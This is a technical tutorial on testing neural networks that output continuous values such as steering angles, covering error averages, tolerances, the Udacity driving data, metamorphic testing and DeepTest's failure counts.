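# Testing Neural Networks with Continuous Outputs

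## Networks that output a number instead of a class

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. A training algorithm runs the network on example inputs, compares each output with a reference output (the label), and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Many of the best-known image networks are classifiers, which score a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits, and return the class with the highest score. A continuous-output network instead returns one or more real numbers. For example, a steering network takes a camera image and returns a steering angle. Statisticians call this kind of prediction regression, so these networks are also called regression networks. Regression testing, which means re-running old tests after a software change, is unrelated.

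Testing a network means running it on chosen inputs and judging the outputs. Researchers designed most testing methods for classifiers. For networks that output a number, some of these methods work without changes, some must be adapted, and some no longer make sense. These differences come from the network's last layer.

### The last layer

A network computes in layers, each one taking the previous layer's results as its input. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class. A function named softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With three classes and raw scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, the first class receives

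p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

and the others follow the same pattern. Suppose the classes are left, straight and right, and the raw scores are 1, 3 and 0.5. Softmax gives 0.11, 0.82 and 0.07, and the classifier returns "straight".

The last layer of a continuous-output network multiplies each of the previous layer's results by a weight and outputs the sum, without a softmax. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) built classifiers and continuous-output networks from the same designs and driving images. For the classifiers, they divided the steering angles at −0.15 and +0.15 (on the dataset's own scale), which made 70% of the images "straight", 15% "left" and 15% "right". For the continuous versions, they removed the softmax layer and used the angle itself instead of a class.

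Dividing the angles into classes loses information. If the label is 0.16, an answer corresponding to 0.14 counts as an error because it falls in a different class, although the two angles are almost the same. An answer corresponding to 1.9, a violent turn, counts as correct because it falls in the same class as the label. A continuous output distinguishes these cases, but testers still have to decide how large an error must be to matter.

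Training usually minimises the squared difference between output and label, which can favour an output that matches none of the labels. If half the recorded drivers at a fork in the road steered to −0.4 and half to +0.4, an output of +0.4 matches half the labels and is off by 0.8 on the rest, for an average squared error of 0.32. An output of 0 is always off by 0.4, for an average of 0.16. Minimising squared error therefore favours 0, which steers the car straight between the two roads. A classifier trained on the same data could return 0.5 for left and 0.5 for right, which would make the tie visible to a tester.

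### Three ways to average an error

Three averages recur in the literature. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error, ignoring its sign. The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squares of the errors. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE, which brings the figure back to the unit of the output. Here is a steering network on three images, with angles in degrees:

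| Image | Label | Output | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | +2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −20 | −11 | +9 | 81 |

The MAE is (2 + 1 + 9) / 3 = 4 degrees. The MSE is 86 / 3, or about 28.7 square degrees, and the RMSE is about 5.4 degrees. The RMSE is higher than the MAE because squaring gives more weight to the 9-degree miss. A second network that missed every label by exactly 4 degrees would have an MAE and an RMSE of 4 degrees.

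The choice between mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) depends on the purpose. *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering Autonomous Vehicles Considering Temporal Dependencies* (2017) points out that large errors are especially undesirable in steering, which favours RMSE, and that both measures ignore the direction of the error. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) relies mainly on MAE because readers can compare it directly with individual steering angles. Neither measure shows where on the road the errors occurred, so a network can score well by steering accurately on long straight stretches even if it fails on a bend.

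### The parts of a test

A test needs an input, here usually an image, and a test oracle, which is the rule for deciding whether the output passes or fails. For a stored image with a label, the oracle compares the network's output with the label. Testers use an adequacy measure to judge how thoroughly a set of inputs has exercised the network, and so when to stop. They use selection to choose which inputs to run, or which to label first, when there are too many for the budget.

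The hardest part of testing is obtaining an oracle, a source of correct outputs to compare with the network's. Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) observe in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* that inputs are often plentiful but correct outputs are not, because nobody would need the network if a program could supply them automatically. In driving data, the human driver's steering provides a label for every recorded moment, but it provides none for an image that a tester has altered, say by adding rain, because no driver steered through the altered scene.

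### What a class label supplies and a number does not

When a network outputs a class, a test passes if the output matches the label, as when both are "7". A steering angle almost never matches its label exactly. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), whose DeepTest was an early and influential testing tool for steering networks, note that an image usually has no single correct angle, because a car can safely tolerate small variations. The tester therefore has to choose a tolerance, and the number of failures depends on that choice.

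A classifier also divides all possible images into regions, one for each class, separated by decision boundaries. An attacker looks for the smallest change that moves an image across a boundary, and it is clear when the attack has succeeded. Some measures of how unusual an input is depend on these boundaries too. One of them, which Byun and colleagues describe, divides the distance from the input to the nearest training example of the predicted class by the distance from that example to its nearest neighbour in another class. This ratio cannot be computed without classes. By contrast, a steering network's output varies continuously, and no point in its range marks where an error begins.

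A classifier's softmax scores look like probabilities, and a tester can use them to guess where the classifier is weak before anyone has labelled the inputs. Byun and colleagues combine the scores into an entropy, which is the negative sum of each score multiplied by its logarithm. Scores of 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07 give an entropy of about 0.59, against a maximum of about 1.10 for three equal scores. The tester then prioritizes inputs with high entropy. A network that outputs only a steering angle of 3 degrees provides no scores for this calculation, so the tester cannot tell from the angle alone how reliable it is.

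Continuous-output networks have no softmax scores and need a substitute for them. This loss is limited because softmax scores are a poor guide to whether a classifier is right, as Byun and colleagues also stress. For example, an attacker can alter an image so that the classifier gives a wrong class a score of 99%.

### The Udacity data and the networks trained on them

Much of the research on testing steering networks uses one public dataset. In 2016 Udacity, an online education company, released camera recordings from a car, invited the public to predict the human driver's steering angle from the images, and scored entries by RMSE. Chernikova and colleagues count 33,608 images. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) gives 33,808 for training and 5,614 for testing. The first two figures differ by one digit, so one may be a misprint. *Controlling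 Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) describes five trips totalling 1,694 seconds, or about 20 images a second at either count. Neighbouring images are therefore nearly identical, and the dataset holds far fewer distinct situations than images.

Four network designs come up often. All use convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect local patterns.

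| Network | Design | Input | Place in the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | Three convolutional networks joined by a final layer | Differences among three consecutive images | 2nd |
| Chauffeur | A convolutional network followed by a recurrent one, which retains information from earlier images | Features from the previous 100 images | 3rd |
| Epoch | One convolutional network with three convolutional layers | One image | 6th |
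| NVIDIA-style | One convolutional network with five convolutional layers, after a design from the chip maker NVIDIA | One image | Not an entry |

Two papers report results for different networks under the name "Epoch". Epoch's trained weights were not public, so Tian and colleagues trained their own copy from the entrant's instructions. Chernikova and colleagues trained another on images they had cropped and shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels.

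### What unit are the Udacity angles in?

The labels are small numbers, mostly near zero, and the papers differ on what they mean. Tian and colleagues interpret them as the angle of the front wheels relative to the car's heading. They say the angle is at most 25 degrees either way and the dataset divides it by 25, so every value lies between −1 and 1. The two comparisons of offline and online testing cited above use the same reading, and both note that it is an interpretation taken from the DeepTest work.

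The claim that the labels are steering angles divided by 25 does not fit the data. Chernikova and colleagues repeat it, yet their summary of the labels has a minimum of −2.05 and a maximum of 1.9. Multiplying these by 25 gives −51 and +47.5 degrees, about twice the supposed limit of 25 degrees and more than the front wheels of an ordinary car can turn.

Udacity's early project description, *Self-Driving Car* (2016), lists recordings by date, weather and length but gives no unit for the steering angle. A code repository named *self driving* lists the contents of a recording from a later Udacity challenge. In that recording, the angle comes from the SteeringWheelAngle field of a SteeringReport message, which refers to the wheel the driver holds. The message travels through ROS (Robot Operating System), a common software framework for robots. ROS's *SteeringReport*, a later definition of a message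 with this name, gives the steering-wheel angle in radians (one radian is about 57.3 degrees). *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* also plots the Udacity angles in radians.

However, a newer software package has its own version of ROS's *SteeringReport*, in which the same field is in degrees. The field's name therefore doesn't show which unit was used in 2016, so the unit has to be inferred from the size of the numbers.

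If the labels were steering-wheel angles in degrees, the driver would never have turned the wheel by much more than 2 degrees. That is impossible on these roads, which *Learning to Steer by Mimicking Features from Heterogeneous Auxiliary Networks* (2018) describes as mainly urban, with sharp curves and busy traffic. If the labels are in radians, they run from about −117 to +109 degrees, roughly a third of a turn each way, which is consistent with ordinary driving.

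The middle of the distribution also supports the radian reading. About 30% of the labels lie beyond ±0.15. On the DeepTest reading, this means the front wheels were turned more than 3.75 degrees. In a simple geometric model, the turning radius equals the wheelbase divided by the tangent of the front-wheel angle. A car with a wheelbase of 2.85 metres would then have spent almost a third of its time in curves with a radius under 44 metres. On the radian reading, 0.15 is 8.6 degrees at the steering wheel. *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) reports that 10 degrees at the steering wheel of its test car corresponds to around 0.5 degrees at the road wheels. At that ratio of 20 to 1, the radius is about 380 metres, which is a gentle bend.

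The labels are almost certainly steering-wheel angles in radians, although Udacity's description does not confirm this. If so, a label of 1 means 57.3 degrees at the steering wheel. The angle at the road wheels depends on the car. *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance* (2017) warns that the conversion differs between nearly all car models, and *vehicle status steering status*, in the documentation of the driving software Autoware, adds that the ratio may vary even within one car. At a steering ratio of 20 to 1, a label of 1 is about 2.9 degrees at the road wheels, whereas the DeepTest interpretation gives 25. Degree figures obtained by multiplying by 25 are therefore too small by a factor of 2.3 for the steering wheel and too large by a factor of almost 9 for the road wheels. This error does not affect comparisons between networks on the raw scale, but it invalidates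 claims about how far a car would have swerved.

The sign convention for steering angles also varies between papers. Chernikova and colleagues treat negative angles as left turns, while left turns are positive in the results of Tian and colleagues. The choice does not affect MAE or RMSE, but it determines whether an attack that pushes the car to the left increases or decreases the predicted angle.

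Tian and colleagues list a reported MSE of 0.06 for both Chauffeur and Rambo, but this figure is probably an RMSE, equivalent to about 3.4 degrees at the steering wheel. The challenge ranked entries by RMSE, and *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* refers to the website's figures as RMSE. An MSE of 0.06 would correspond to an RMSE of about 0.245, while a network that always returned the average label would have an RMSE of about 0.27 on the images that Chernikova and colleagues summarise. The comparison is rough, since the challenge scored entries on other images, but it is hard to believe that networks barely better than a constant took second and third place.

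### An aircraft on the ground, and newer driving networks

TaxiNet is a research prototype for aircraft that taxi along a runway. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, and the angle between its heading and that line, from an image. Byun and colleagues trained a version on 40,000 samples from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. They varied position, angle and weather, but used only one runway and one aircraft type, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan.

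TaxiNet measures the aircraft's distance from the line, and the simulator that placed the aircraft has the exact value to use as an oracle. A steering network instead recommends an action, and its label records what one driver did. A deviation from the label is therefore clearly an error for TaxiNet, while a deviation of the same relative size may reflect driving style for a steering network. TaxiNet also has two outputs in different units, a length and an angle, so any single error figure depends on how the tester weights them.

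In 2025 and 2026, some driving networks still output a steering angle, as in the Udacity challenge, or a curvature. Many others output waypoints (positions that the car should pass through) or a trajectory (positions with times attached), which a separate controller converts into steering and speed. Some choose from a fixed list of candidate trajectories by scoring each one, as a classifier scores classes. Networks that predict waypoints or trajectories directly output a longer list of real numbers, and the tester still has to decide how large a deviation from the reference counts as an error.

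## Deciding when a numerical output is wrong

A continuous output almost never matches its label exactly, so testers need a definition of error to replace misclassification. Researchers use several definitions, which can give different verdicts on the same output. In the formulas below, y is the label, ŷ is the network's output and τ is the tolerance.

### Distance from the label

The most direct definition counts an output as wrong when it lies further from the label than the tolerance:

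|ŷ − y| > τ

*Incorporating Orientations into End-to-end Driving Model for Steering Control* (2021) uses a tolerance of 5 degrees and cites earlier work that used 6. The paper argues that this measure is better than counting how often a human has to take over the wheel, because that count does not distinguish an error of 5 degrees from one of 15. A fixed tolerance has a similar weakness, since errors of 6 and 60 degrees both count as one failure. A network that always steers nearly straight can also score well if most of the recorded road is straight, so the paper reports the standard deviation of the outputs too, which is small for such a network.

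The tolerance can instead grow with the label. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, reason that a small discrepancy matters less when the driver is turning sharply. Their relative rule counts an error when

|ŷ − y| ≥ α|y|

With α = 0.1, the rule allows almost 7 degrees of error for a label of 70 degrees, almost 0.1 for a label of 1 degree, and none for a label of 0. This makes it very strict on straight roads, where labels are close to 0. In one of the simulated towns, a network completed 96% of its trips even though 89% of its outputs on recorded images broke the rule. The rule can help rank networks, but a single failure is weak evidence that the output is wrong.

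Both formulas ignore the sign of the error, although one direction is often worse. If a network forecasts electricity demand, a forecast that is too low may leave homes without power, while one that is too high wastes fuel. A tester can set a separate limit for each side, or count only the harmful side. For a car in a bend, the following rule counts only steering that is too weak:

sign(y) × (y − ŷ) > τ

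Steering too sharply can also take a car out of its lane, on the inside of the bend, so it is usually safer to set different limits for steering too much and too little than to check only one.

### Change from the network's own output

When a tester alters an image, the network's output on the original can serve as the reference. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, count an alteration φ, such as added fog, as a successful attack on the network N when

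|N(φ(x)) − N(x)| ≥ θ

where θ is the smallest change that matters. This definition needs no label, so it also works on unlabelled images. It does require that the alteration leave the correct answer unchanged. Machiraju and Balasubramanian express this as a condition on people: a human should give the same answer for both images, even if the images look different.

However, the rule does not detect an error already present in the original output. A network that returned the same angle for every image would pass every time. Tian and colleagues avoid this by comparing the output on the altered image with the original image's label, using a tolerance based on the network's usual error.

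*Learning On-Road Visual Control for Self-Driving Vehicles with Auxiliary Tasks* (2018) offers another measure that needs no label, the mean continuity error, which is based on how much the output changes from one video frame to the next. It detects jerky steering but not smooth steering in the wrong direction.

### Change of direction class

Testers can also convert angles into direction classes with a cut-off σ:

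Q(y) = −1 (left) if y < −σ, 0 (straight) if −σ ≤ y < σ, and +1 (right) if y ≥ σ

An output is then wrong when Q(ŷ) ≠ Q(y). Codevilla and colleagues applied this rule to networks that predict an angle. Chernikova and colleagues instead trained classifiers on the three classes. They chose a cut-off of 0.15 based on the distribution of the labels and advice from driving experts. Their two classifiers were right on 90% and 86% of images. A classifier that always predicted "straight" would be right on 70%.

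Converting numerical outputs into classes allows testers to use methods designed for classifiers, but it hides even large errors when the output stays in the correct class. It also makes steering left count as no worse than going straight when the correct action is to steer right.

### Five outputs, six definitions

In this invented example, a steering network runs on five images, first without fog and then with fog added. Steering-wheel angles are in degrees, with left turns negative. The fixed tolerance, the one-sided rule and the change from the network's own output all use a limit of 5 degrees. The relative rule allows 10%. The direction classes divide at 8.6 degrees, which is the threshold of 0.15 from Chernikova and colleagues if we read it as radians.

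| Image | Label | Output without fog | Output with fog | Error with fog | Rules that the output with fog fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | Relative |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 10 | +2 | Relative, direction class |
| 3 | 70 | 75 | 76 | +6 | Fixed tolerance |
| 4 | −20 | −27 | −21 | −1 | Change from own output |
| 5 | −25 | −12 | −11 | +14 | Fixed tolerance, relative, one-sided |

The sixth definition applies to the whole set. The mean absolute error (MAE) with fog is 24 / 5 = 4.8 degrees, so the network passes if the limit for the average is also 5 degrees.

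Image 5 shows the dangerous error, because the network turns the wheel less than half as far as the bend requires. For small angles, a constant steering error e, in radians at the steering wheel, moves a car sideways from its intended path by roughly

d = s² × e / (2 × r × L)

after s metres, where r is the steering ratio and L the wheelbase. With the ratio of 20 and the wheelbase of 2.85 metres used earlier, an error of 14 degrees puts the car 1.9 metres off its path after 30 metres.

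Comparing the output with the network's own output without fog misses this error, because the network was almost as wrong without fog and its output hardly changed. Only the output for image 4 fails that comparison, and there the fog brought the angle closer to the label. Comparing classes also misses the error, because the label and the output are both in the class "left".

### What an average hides

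One bad error is easier to miss in an average when the test set is larger. If the tester adds 95 images with errors of 1 degree each, the MAE falls from 4.8 to 1.2 degrees and the root mean squared error (RMSE) from 6.9 to 1.8, but the car still fails to take the bend in image 5.

Codevilla and colleagues found a similar case among the 45 networks they trained in CARLA, a driving simulator. Two networks had similar average errors on recorded images. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. On the recorded images, the network that crashed had made a large error in a turn, but this error had little effect on its average.

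Separate averages for different kinds of road are more informative than a single overall average. Codevilla and colleagues also examined three networks that use real video to choose among accelerating, braking, steering left and steering right. Overall accuracy ranged from 78% to 83%. All three networks were about 90% accurate on straight driving, but their accuracy in turns was between 32% and 51%.

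Another option is to weight the errors. Since a steering error matters more at high speed, Codevilla and colleagues multiplied each error by the car's speed. They also summed the signed, speed-weighted errors over several consecutive images before taking the absolute value. Errors that alternate between left and right then cancel out, while a steady bias to one side accumulates, as it would on the road.

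Codevilla and colleagues then compared each measure with the share of trips that the networks completed. For each measure, they included only the half of the networks that scored better on it, driving in a town absent from the training data. The table gives the strength of the correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

| Measure on recorded images | Correlation with completed trips |
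|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.39 |
| MAE | 0.61 |
| Relative rule | 0.64 |
| Direction class | 0.65 |

To their surprise, neither speed weighting nor summing over time improved on plain MAE.

The relative and direction rules lost their advantage in a harder test. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 variants of a newer driving network on longer routes and scored them on both distance completed and traffic violations. The correlation with this score was 0.56 for the relative rule and only 0.22 for direction classes. Aich and colleagues reached 0.69 by giving more weight to images on which the network's output varied when they randomly switched off parts of it. Their measure also combines several errors with optimised weights, so some of the gain may come from that tuning, and like the others it cannot replace a driving test.

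An average error can also mislead when it is reported as accuracy. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1 − RMSE as the "accuracy" of steering networks. This figure is not the share of correct outputs, and it depends on the unit of the labels. One network's "accuracy" is 98.41%, which implies an RMSE of about 0.016 on the scale of the Udacity labels. If those labels are in radians, converting to degrees raises the RMSE to 0.91 and lowers the "accuracy" to 9%.

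### What the ISO/IEC standards list

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), the first part of a joint series by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, treats continuous outputs separately from classification, under the heading "interpolation". Its example measures are RMSE, maximum error, and the correlation between actual and predicted values.

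For the five outputs with fog, the RMSE is 6.9 degrees, the maximum error is 14 degrees and the correlation is 0.99. The correlation is nearly perfect despite the failure in image 5 because it measures only whether outputs and labels rise and fall together linearly. A network that always turned the wheel half as far as it should would have a correlation of exactly 1. The maximum error reveals the failure, but it depends on a single image, so one wrong label can determine the result. Testers still have to choose a limit for each measure.

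According to the second part, ISO/IEC (2023), statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system keeps its level of performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires formal, mathematical analysis. In June 2026, ISO/IEC listed a third part, on choosing and applying statistical methods, as a draft on which voting had closed.

### Outputs with several components

TaxiNet, the aircraft-taxiing network, outputs a distance and an angle, which a tester cannot add directly. Byun and colleagues scale both to the range from −1 to 1, average the two absolute errors, and count an output as wrong when the average exceeds 0.25:

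(|e₁| + |e₂|) / 2 > 0.25

The paper gives no reason for choosing 0.25 as the limit. It also states that the average always lies between 0 and 1, but two numbers between −1 and 1 can differ by as much as 2. The limit is therefore an eighth of the largest possible error, not a quarter as the paper's description suggests.

Averaging also lets an accurate component compensate for an inaccurate one. Errors of 0.48 in distance and 0 in angle average 0.24 and pass, while errors of 0.26 in both fail. If 1 on the distance scale stood for 10 metres, the passing output would misplace the aircraft by 4.8 metres. A tester can prevent this by giving each component its own tolerance, in its own unit, and failing the output if either error exceeds its tolerance.

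Byun and colleagues' results also show that the share of large errors can grow much faster than the average error. One TaxiNet network's average error roughly doubled, from 0.039 on the validation data to 0.076 on the test data, while the share of outputs with errors over the limit rose by a factor of 23, from 0.10% to 2.27%.

Networks that output waypoints avoid the problem of units because every component is a position. Testers still have to decide which positions matter most. They can average the error over all waypoints or use only the distance between the last predicted waypoint and the last recorded one. Aich and colleagues found that this final distance tracked driving quality better than either the relative rule or direction classes.

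### Where a tolerance can come from

The tolerance can be based on the network's own normal error. Tian and colleagues use a multiple of its mean squared error on unaltered images, so an alteration counts as harmful only if it makes the network noticeably worse than usual. This is reasonable for measuring the effect of fog or rain, but it gives less accurate networks a wider tolerance. In their measurements, Epoch's error figure was 0.10 and Rambo's was 0.05, so Epoch is allowed larger errors. This tolerance shows only whether a network has become worse than usual, not whether it is safe.

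A tester could also base the acceptable range on how much human drivers differ, by recording many people on the same stretch of road and accepting any angle within the range that most of them chose. If nearly all drivers steer between 18 and 26 degrees at some point in a bend, an output of 20 is acceptable and one of 35 is not. This requires repeated drives at similar speeds and positions in the lane, but a typical recording contains only one driver's angle for each image. The method also fails where drivers split into groups, such as at a fork, because the range between left and right includes steering straight ahead.

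A tolerance can also follow from a system requirement, such as staying in lane. Suppose that a car 1.8 metres wide drives in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, which leaves 0.85 metres on each side. Suppose also that a steering error may last 2 seconds before anything corrects it. Solving the earlier formula for the error gives

e = 2 × r × L × d / s²

At 50 km/h the car covers 27.8 metres in 2 seconds, and the largest acceptable error at the steering wheel is 7.2 degrees. At 100 km/h it covers twice the distance in the same time, and the limit falls to a quarter, 1.8 degrees. A fixed tolerance of 5 degrees would therefore be strict enough at 50 km/h but far too loose at 100 km/h.

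The result depends heavily on the assumption that the error lasts 2 seconds, which at 20 images a second means 40 wrong outputs in a row. An error of 14 degrees on a single image would last a twentieth of a second and, at 50 km/h, turn the car by less than 0.2 degrees. A tolerance for single images can only approximate a requirement about the car's path, so some testers run the whole system and count lane departures instead.

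### Testing many tolerances at once

When no requirement sets the tolerance, a tester can try several. Byun et al. and Chernikova et al. each use only one, so their results might change with a different tolerance. Zhang et al. count steering failures at 11 tolerances, from 0 to 25 degrees in steps of 2.5, and report the average count.

Suppose network A is off by 4 degrees on each of 100 images, while network B is off by 1 degree on 90 images and by 20 degrees on the other 10. At a threshold of 2.5 degrees, A has 100 failures and B has 10. At 5 degrees, A has none and B still has 10, so the choice of threshold determines which network looks better. A sweep, which counts failures at a range of thresholds, avoids this dependence on a single cut-off.

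Averaging over thresholds does not show which errors are dangerous. Over the 11 thresholds, A averages 18.2 failures and B averages 15.5, so B looks better despite its ten errors of 20 degrees. Each error counts once for every threshold it exceeds. An error of 1 degree exceeds only the threshold of 0, so it counts once. An error of 14 degrees, which could take a car off the road, counts six times, the same as six trivial errors of 1 degree. Any error above 25 degrees counts 11 times, whether it is 26 degrees or 90.

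The averaged count is in effect an MAE, rounded to steps and capped at 25 degrees, and it hides dangerous errors in much the same way. The threshold of 0 also inflates the result, since almost every output differs from its label. Zhang and colleagues selected 125 images on average, so this threshold alone adds about 11 failures to each score. For comparison, random selection scored 27 in total for one network.

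The individual counts are more informative than their average. A tester can see from them that A never errs by more than 5 degrees and that B errs by more than 17.5 degrees on ten images. The tester can then check whether those images show an empty straight road or a bend.

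## Finding errors without labels by comparing related outputs

A tolerance is useful only when the tester has something to compare the output with. Altered images have no recorded angle, and asking people to label thousands of them would be slow and expensive. Two techniques from ordinary software testing reduce the need for labels. Metamorphic testing runs one network on two related inputs and checks how the outputs relate. Differential testing runs several networks on the same input and looks for disagreement.

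### Relations between two outputs

*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2018) illustrates metamorphic testing with a program that computes sines. A tester who does not know the sine of 0.7 can still run the program on 0.7 and −0.7 and check that sin(−0.7) = −sin(0.7). If the results break this metamorphic relation, the program has a bug.

For a steering network, the usual relation is that an alteration such as added fog should leave the output almost unchanged. Other relations specify how the output should change. If a tester mirrors an image of an empty road, the steering angle should keep its size and change its sign. If a tester moves TaxiNet's simulated aircraft 1 metre sideways, the distance output should change by 1 metre. Unlike the fog relation, the TaxiNet relation would expose a network that returns the same number for every image.

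A broken relation shows that at least one output is wrong, but not which one. If two images have the same correct angle, only a difference of more than 2τ between their outputs guarantees that at least one is off by more than the tester's tolerance τ. For example, if the correct angle is 10 degrees and τ is 5 degrees, outputs of 6 and 14 degrees differ by 8 degrees, yet both are acceptable.

### How DeepTest alters images

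Tian and colleagues applied metamorphic testing to Chauffeur, Epoch and Rambo with their tool DeepTest. They used seven simple transformations at a range of settings:

| Transformation | Effect | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Adds a constant to every pixel value | 10 to 100 |
| Contrast | Multiplies every pixel value by a constant | 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Blur | Mixes each pixel with its neighbours | Four kinds of filter |
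| Translation | Shifts the image horizontally and vertically | 10 to 100 pixels each way |
| Scaling | Enlarges the image | 1.5 to 6 times |
| Horizontal shear | Slants the image | Factors of −1.0 to −0.1 |
| Rotation | Turns the image | 3 to 30 degrees |

They also produced fog and rain by combining filters from Adobe Photoshop.

Transformations can be combined in far too many ways to try them all, so DeepTest includes a greedy search, which keeps any combination that brings an immediate gain. The gain is in neuron coverage, the share of the network's computing units (neurons) whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test image. The search works as follows:

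1. Take an image from a stack that initially holds the unaltered images, called seeds.
2. Pick two transformations with random settings. If some transformations have already raised coverage for this image, take one of the two from that list.
3. Apply both. If the result raises coverage, save it as a test, put it on the stack and add both transformations to the list.
4. If coverage does not rise, count a failed attempt. After a fixed number of failures, move on to the next image.

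From 100 seeds, the search produced 254 images for Chauffeur's convolutional part, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. Because saved images return to the stack, one image can accumulate many alterations. The search selects images for the unusual activity they cause inside the network, not for wrong steering angles. Tian and colleagues justify this choice with a correlation between coverage and steering output, although its strength and direction differ between networks.

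### A tolerance based on the network's usual error

DeepTest accepts an output on an altered image if

(y − N(φ(x)))² ≤ λ × MSE

where y is the label of the unaltered image, N(φ(x)) is the network's output on the altered one, MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images, and λ is a number that the tester chooses. With λ = 5, the error may be up to √5, or about 2.2, times the network's usual RMSE.

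This rule saves the tester from labelling altered images, but it still needs a label for every seed. It also reports errors that the alteration did not cause. If the label is 0.6 and the network returns 0 both with and without fog, the output on the foggy image can still break the rule.

Tian and colleagues list an MSE of 0.06 for Chauffeur. With λ = 5, the largest acceptable error is √(5 × 0.06), or 0.55 in the labels' units. If the labels are steering-wheel angles in radians, that is 31 degrees. With the steering ratio of 20 and wheelbase of 2.85 metres used earlier, a constant error of that size would put the car 4.3 metres off its path after 30 metres, more than the width of a lane. A network that always returned 0 would pass on at least the 70% of images whose labels lie within ±0.15.

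However, the figure of 0.06 is probably an RMSE. The result for Epoch, which Tian and colleagues measured as 0.10, supports this. If that were an MSE, the RMSE would be 0.32, which is worse than a network would get by always returning the average label.

The results in *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) also suggest that Chauffeur's reported error of 0.06 is an RMSE rather than an MSE. The paper reports 1 − MSE of 99.91% to 99.96% for three NVIDIA-style networks on Udacity data, which implies an MSE between 0.0004 and 0.0009. An MSE of 0.06 would be at least 66 times as large. If 0.06 is Chauffeur's RMSE, its MSE is 0.0036, which is 4 to 9 times the error of those networks and a much more believable gap.

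With an MSE of 0.0036, the largest acceptable error at λ = 5 is 0.13, or 7.7 degrees at the steering wheel. It is unclear which number DeepTest used in the rule. If the program used 0.06 as the MSE, the tolerance was 0.55, whether or not 0.06 is actually an MSE. The table shows Chauffeur's tolerance in steering-wheel degrees for both values, with the number of failures across all three networks.

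| λ | Tolerance if 0.06 is an MSE | Tolerance if 0.06 is an RMSE | Simple transformations | Fog | Rain | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 3.4 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 5 | 31 | 7.7 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 44 | 10.9 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

Raising λ from 1 to 10 roughly triples the tolerance. Rain failures then fall by 99% but fog failures by only 69%, so fog more often pushed the output very far from the label. The counts for simple transformations also depend on a filter whose threshold, ε, is set here to 0.03.

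### What the 6,339 failures consist of

Tian and colleagues broke down the results for λ = 5 and ε = 0.03 by network. They also looked through the reported failures and marked those whose output they considered safe.

| Alteration | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 | 27 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 | 23 |
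| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 | 34 |
| Greedy search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 | 46 |
| All | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 | 130 |

The paper's running text gives 4,448 failures for rain and 741 for fog, but the counts for the individual networks show that these totals are swapped.

Almost two thirds of the failures come from one network, Rambo, in fog. They may also represent few distinct situations, because at 20 images a second, 4,112 consecutive images cover less than three and a half minutes of driving.

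The 130 false reports are 2% of the total, but the share varies widely, and for Rambo in rain it is 11 out of 27. Tian and colleagues call their review subjective and approximate. The review covered only the failures the tool reported, so it can't be used to estimate how many errors the tool missed.

They also report that altered images that broke the rule had a mean squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.035 for the same images before alteration. The rule selects images with large errors, so this difference does not independently confirm that the outputs were wrong.

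Tian and colleagues got more practical evidence by retraining Epoch with a random 66% of the foggy and rainy images and testing it on the rest. Its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The random split probably exaggerates the gain, since many test images had near-duplicates in the training data.

### When the altered image needs a different angle

The rule assumes that the correct steering angle stays the same after the alteration. This is reasonable for a small change in brightness but not for a large sideways shift. In an image that is 640 pixels wide and covers a field of view of 60 degrees, a sideways shift of 100 pixels makes the road look roughly as it would if the car were pointing 10 degrees away from its actual heading. A good driver would steer back towards the road, but if the network does the same, DeepTest may wrongly report a failure. Rotation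 causes a similar problem. Rotating the image by 30 degrees makes a straight road run diagonally across it, and the correct steering angle is then unclear.

To reduce these false reports, Tian and colleagues filter the simple transformations. For each transformation and setting, they compute the network's error over all images altered in that way, still using the original labels. They keep the setting only if

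|MSE on altered images − MSE on original images| ≤ ε

A rotation of 30 degrees that greatly increases the average error therefore drops out, while a rotation of 3 degrees may stay.

However, the filter uses the network under test to determine which alterations are fair. If slightly brighter images make the network fail almost everywhere, its average error rises and the filter discards the brightness setting, even though the correct angles have not changed. If a large shift does not change the network's outputs, its average error stays the same and the filter accepts the shift, even though the correct angles have changed. The filter works best when an alteration causes a few large errors and leaves most outputs almost unchanged.

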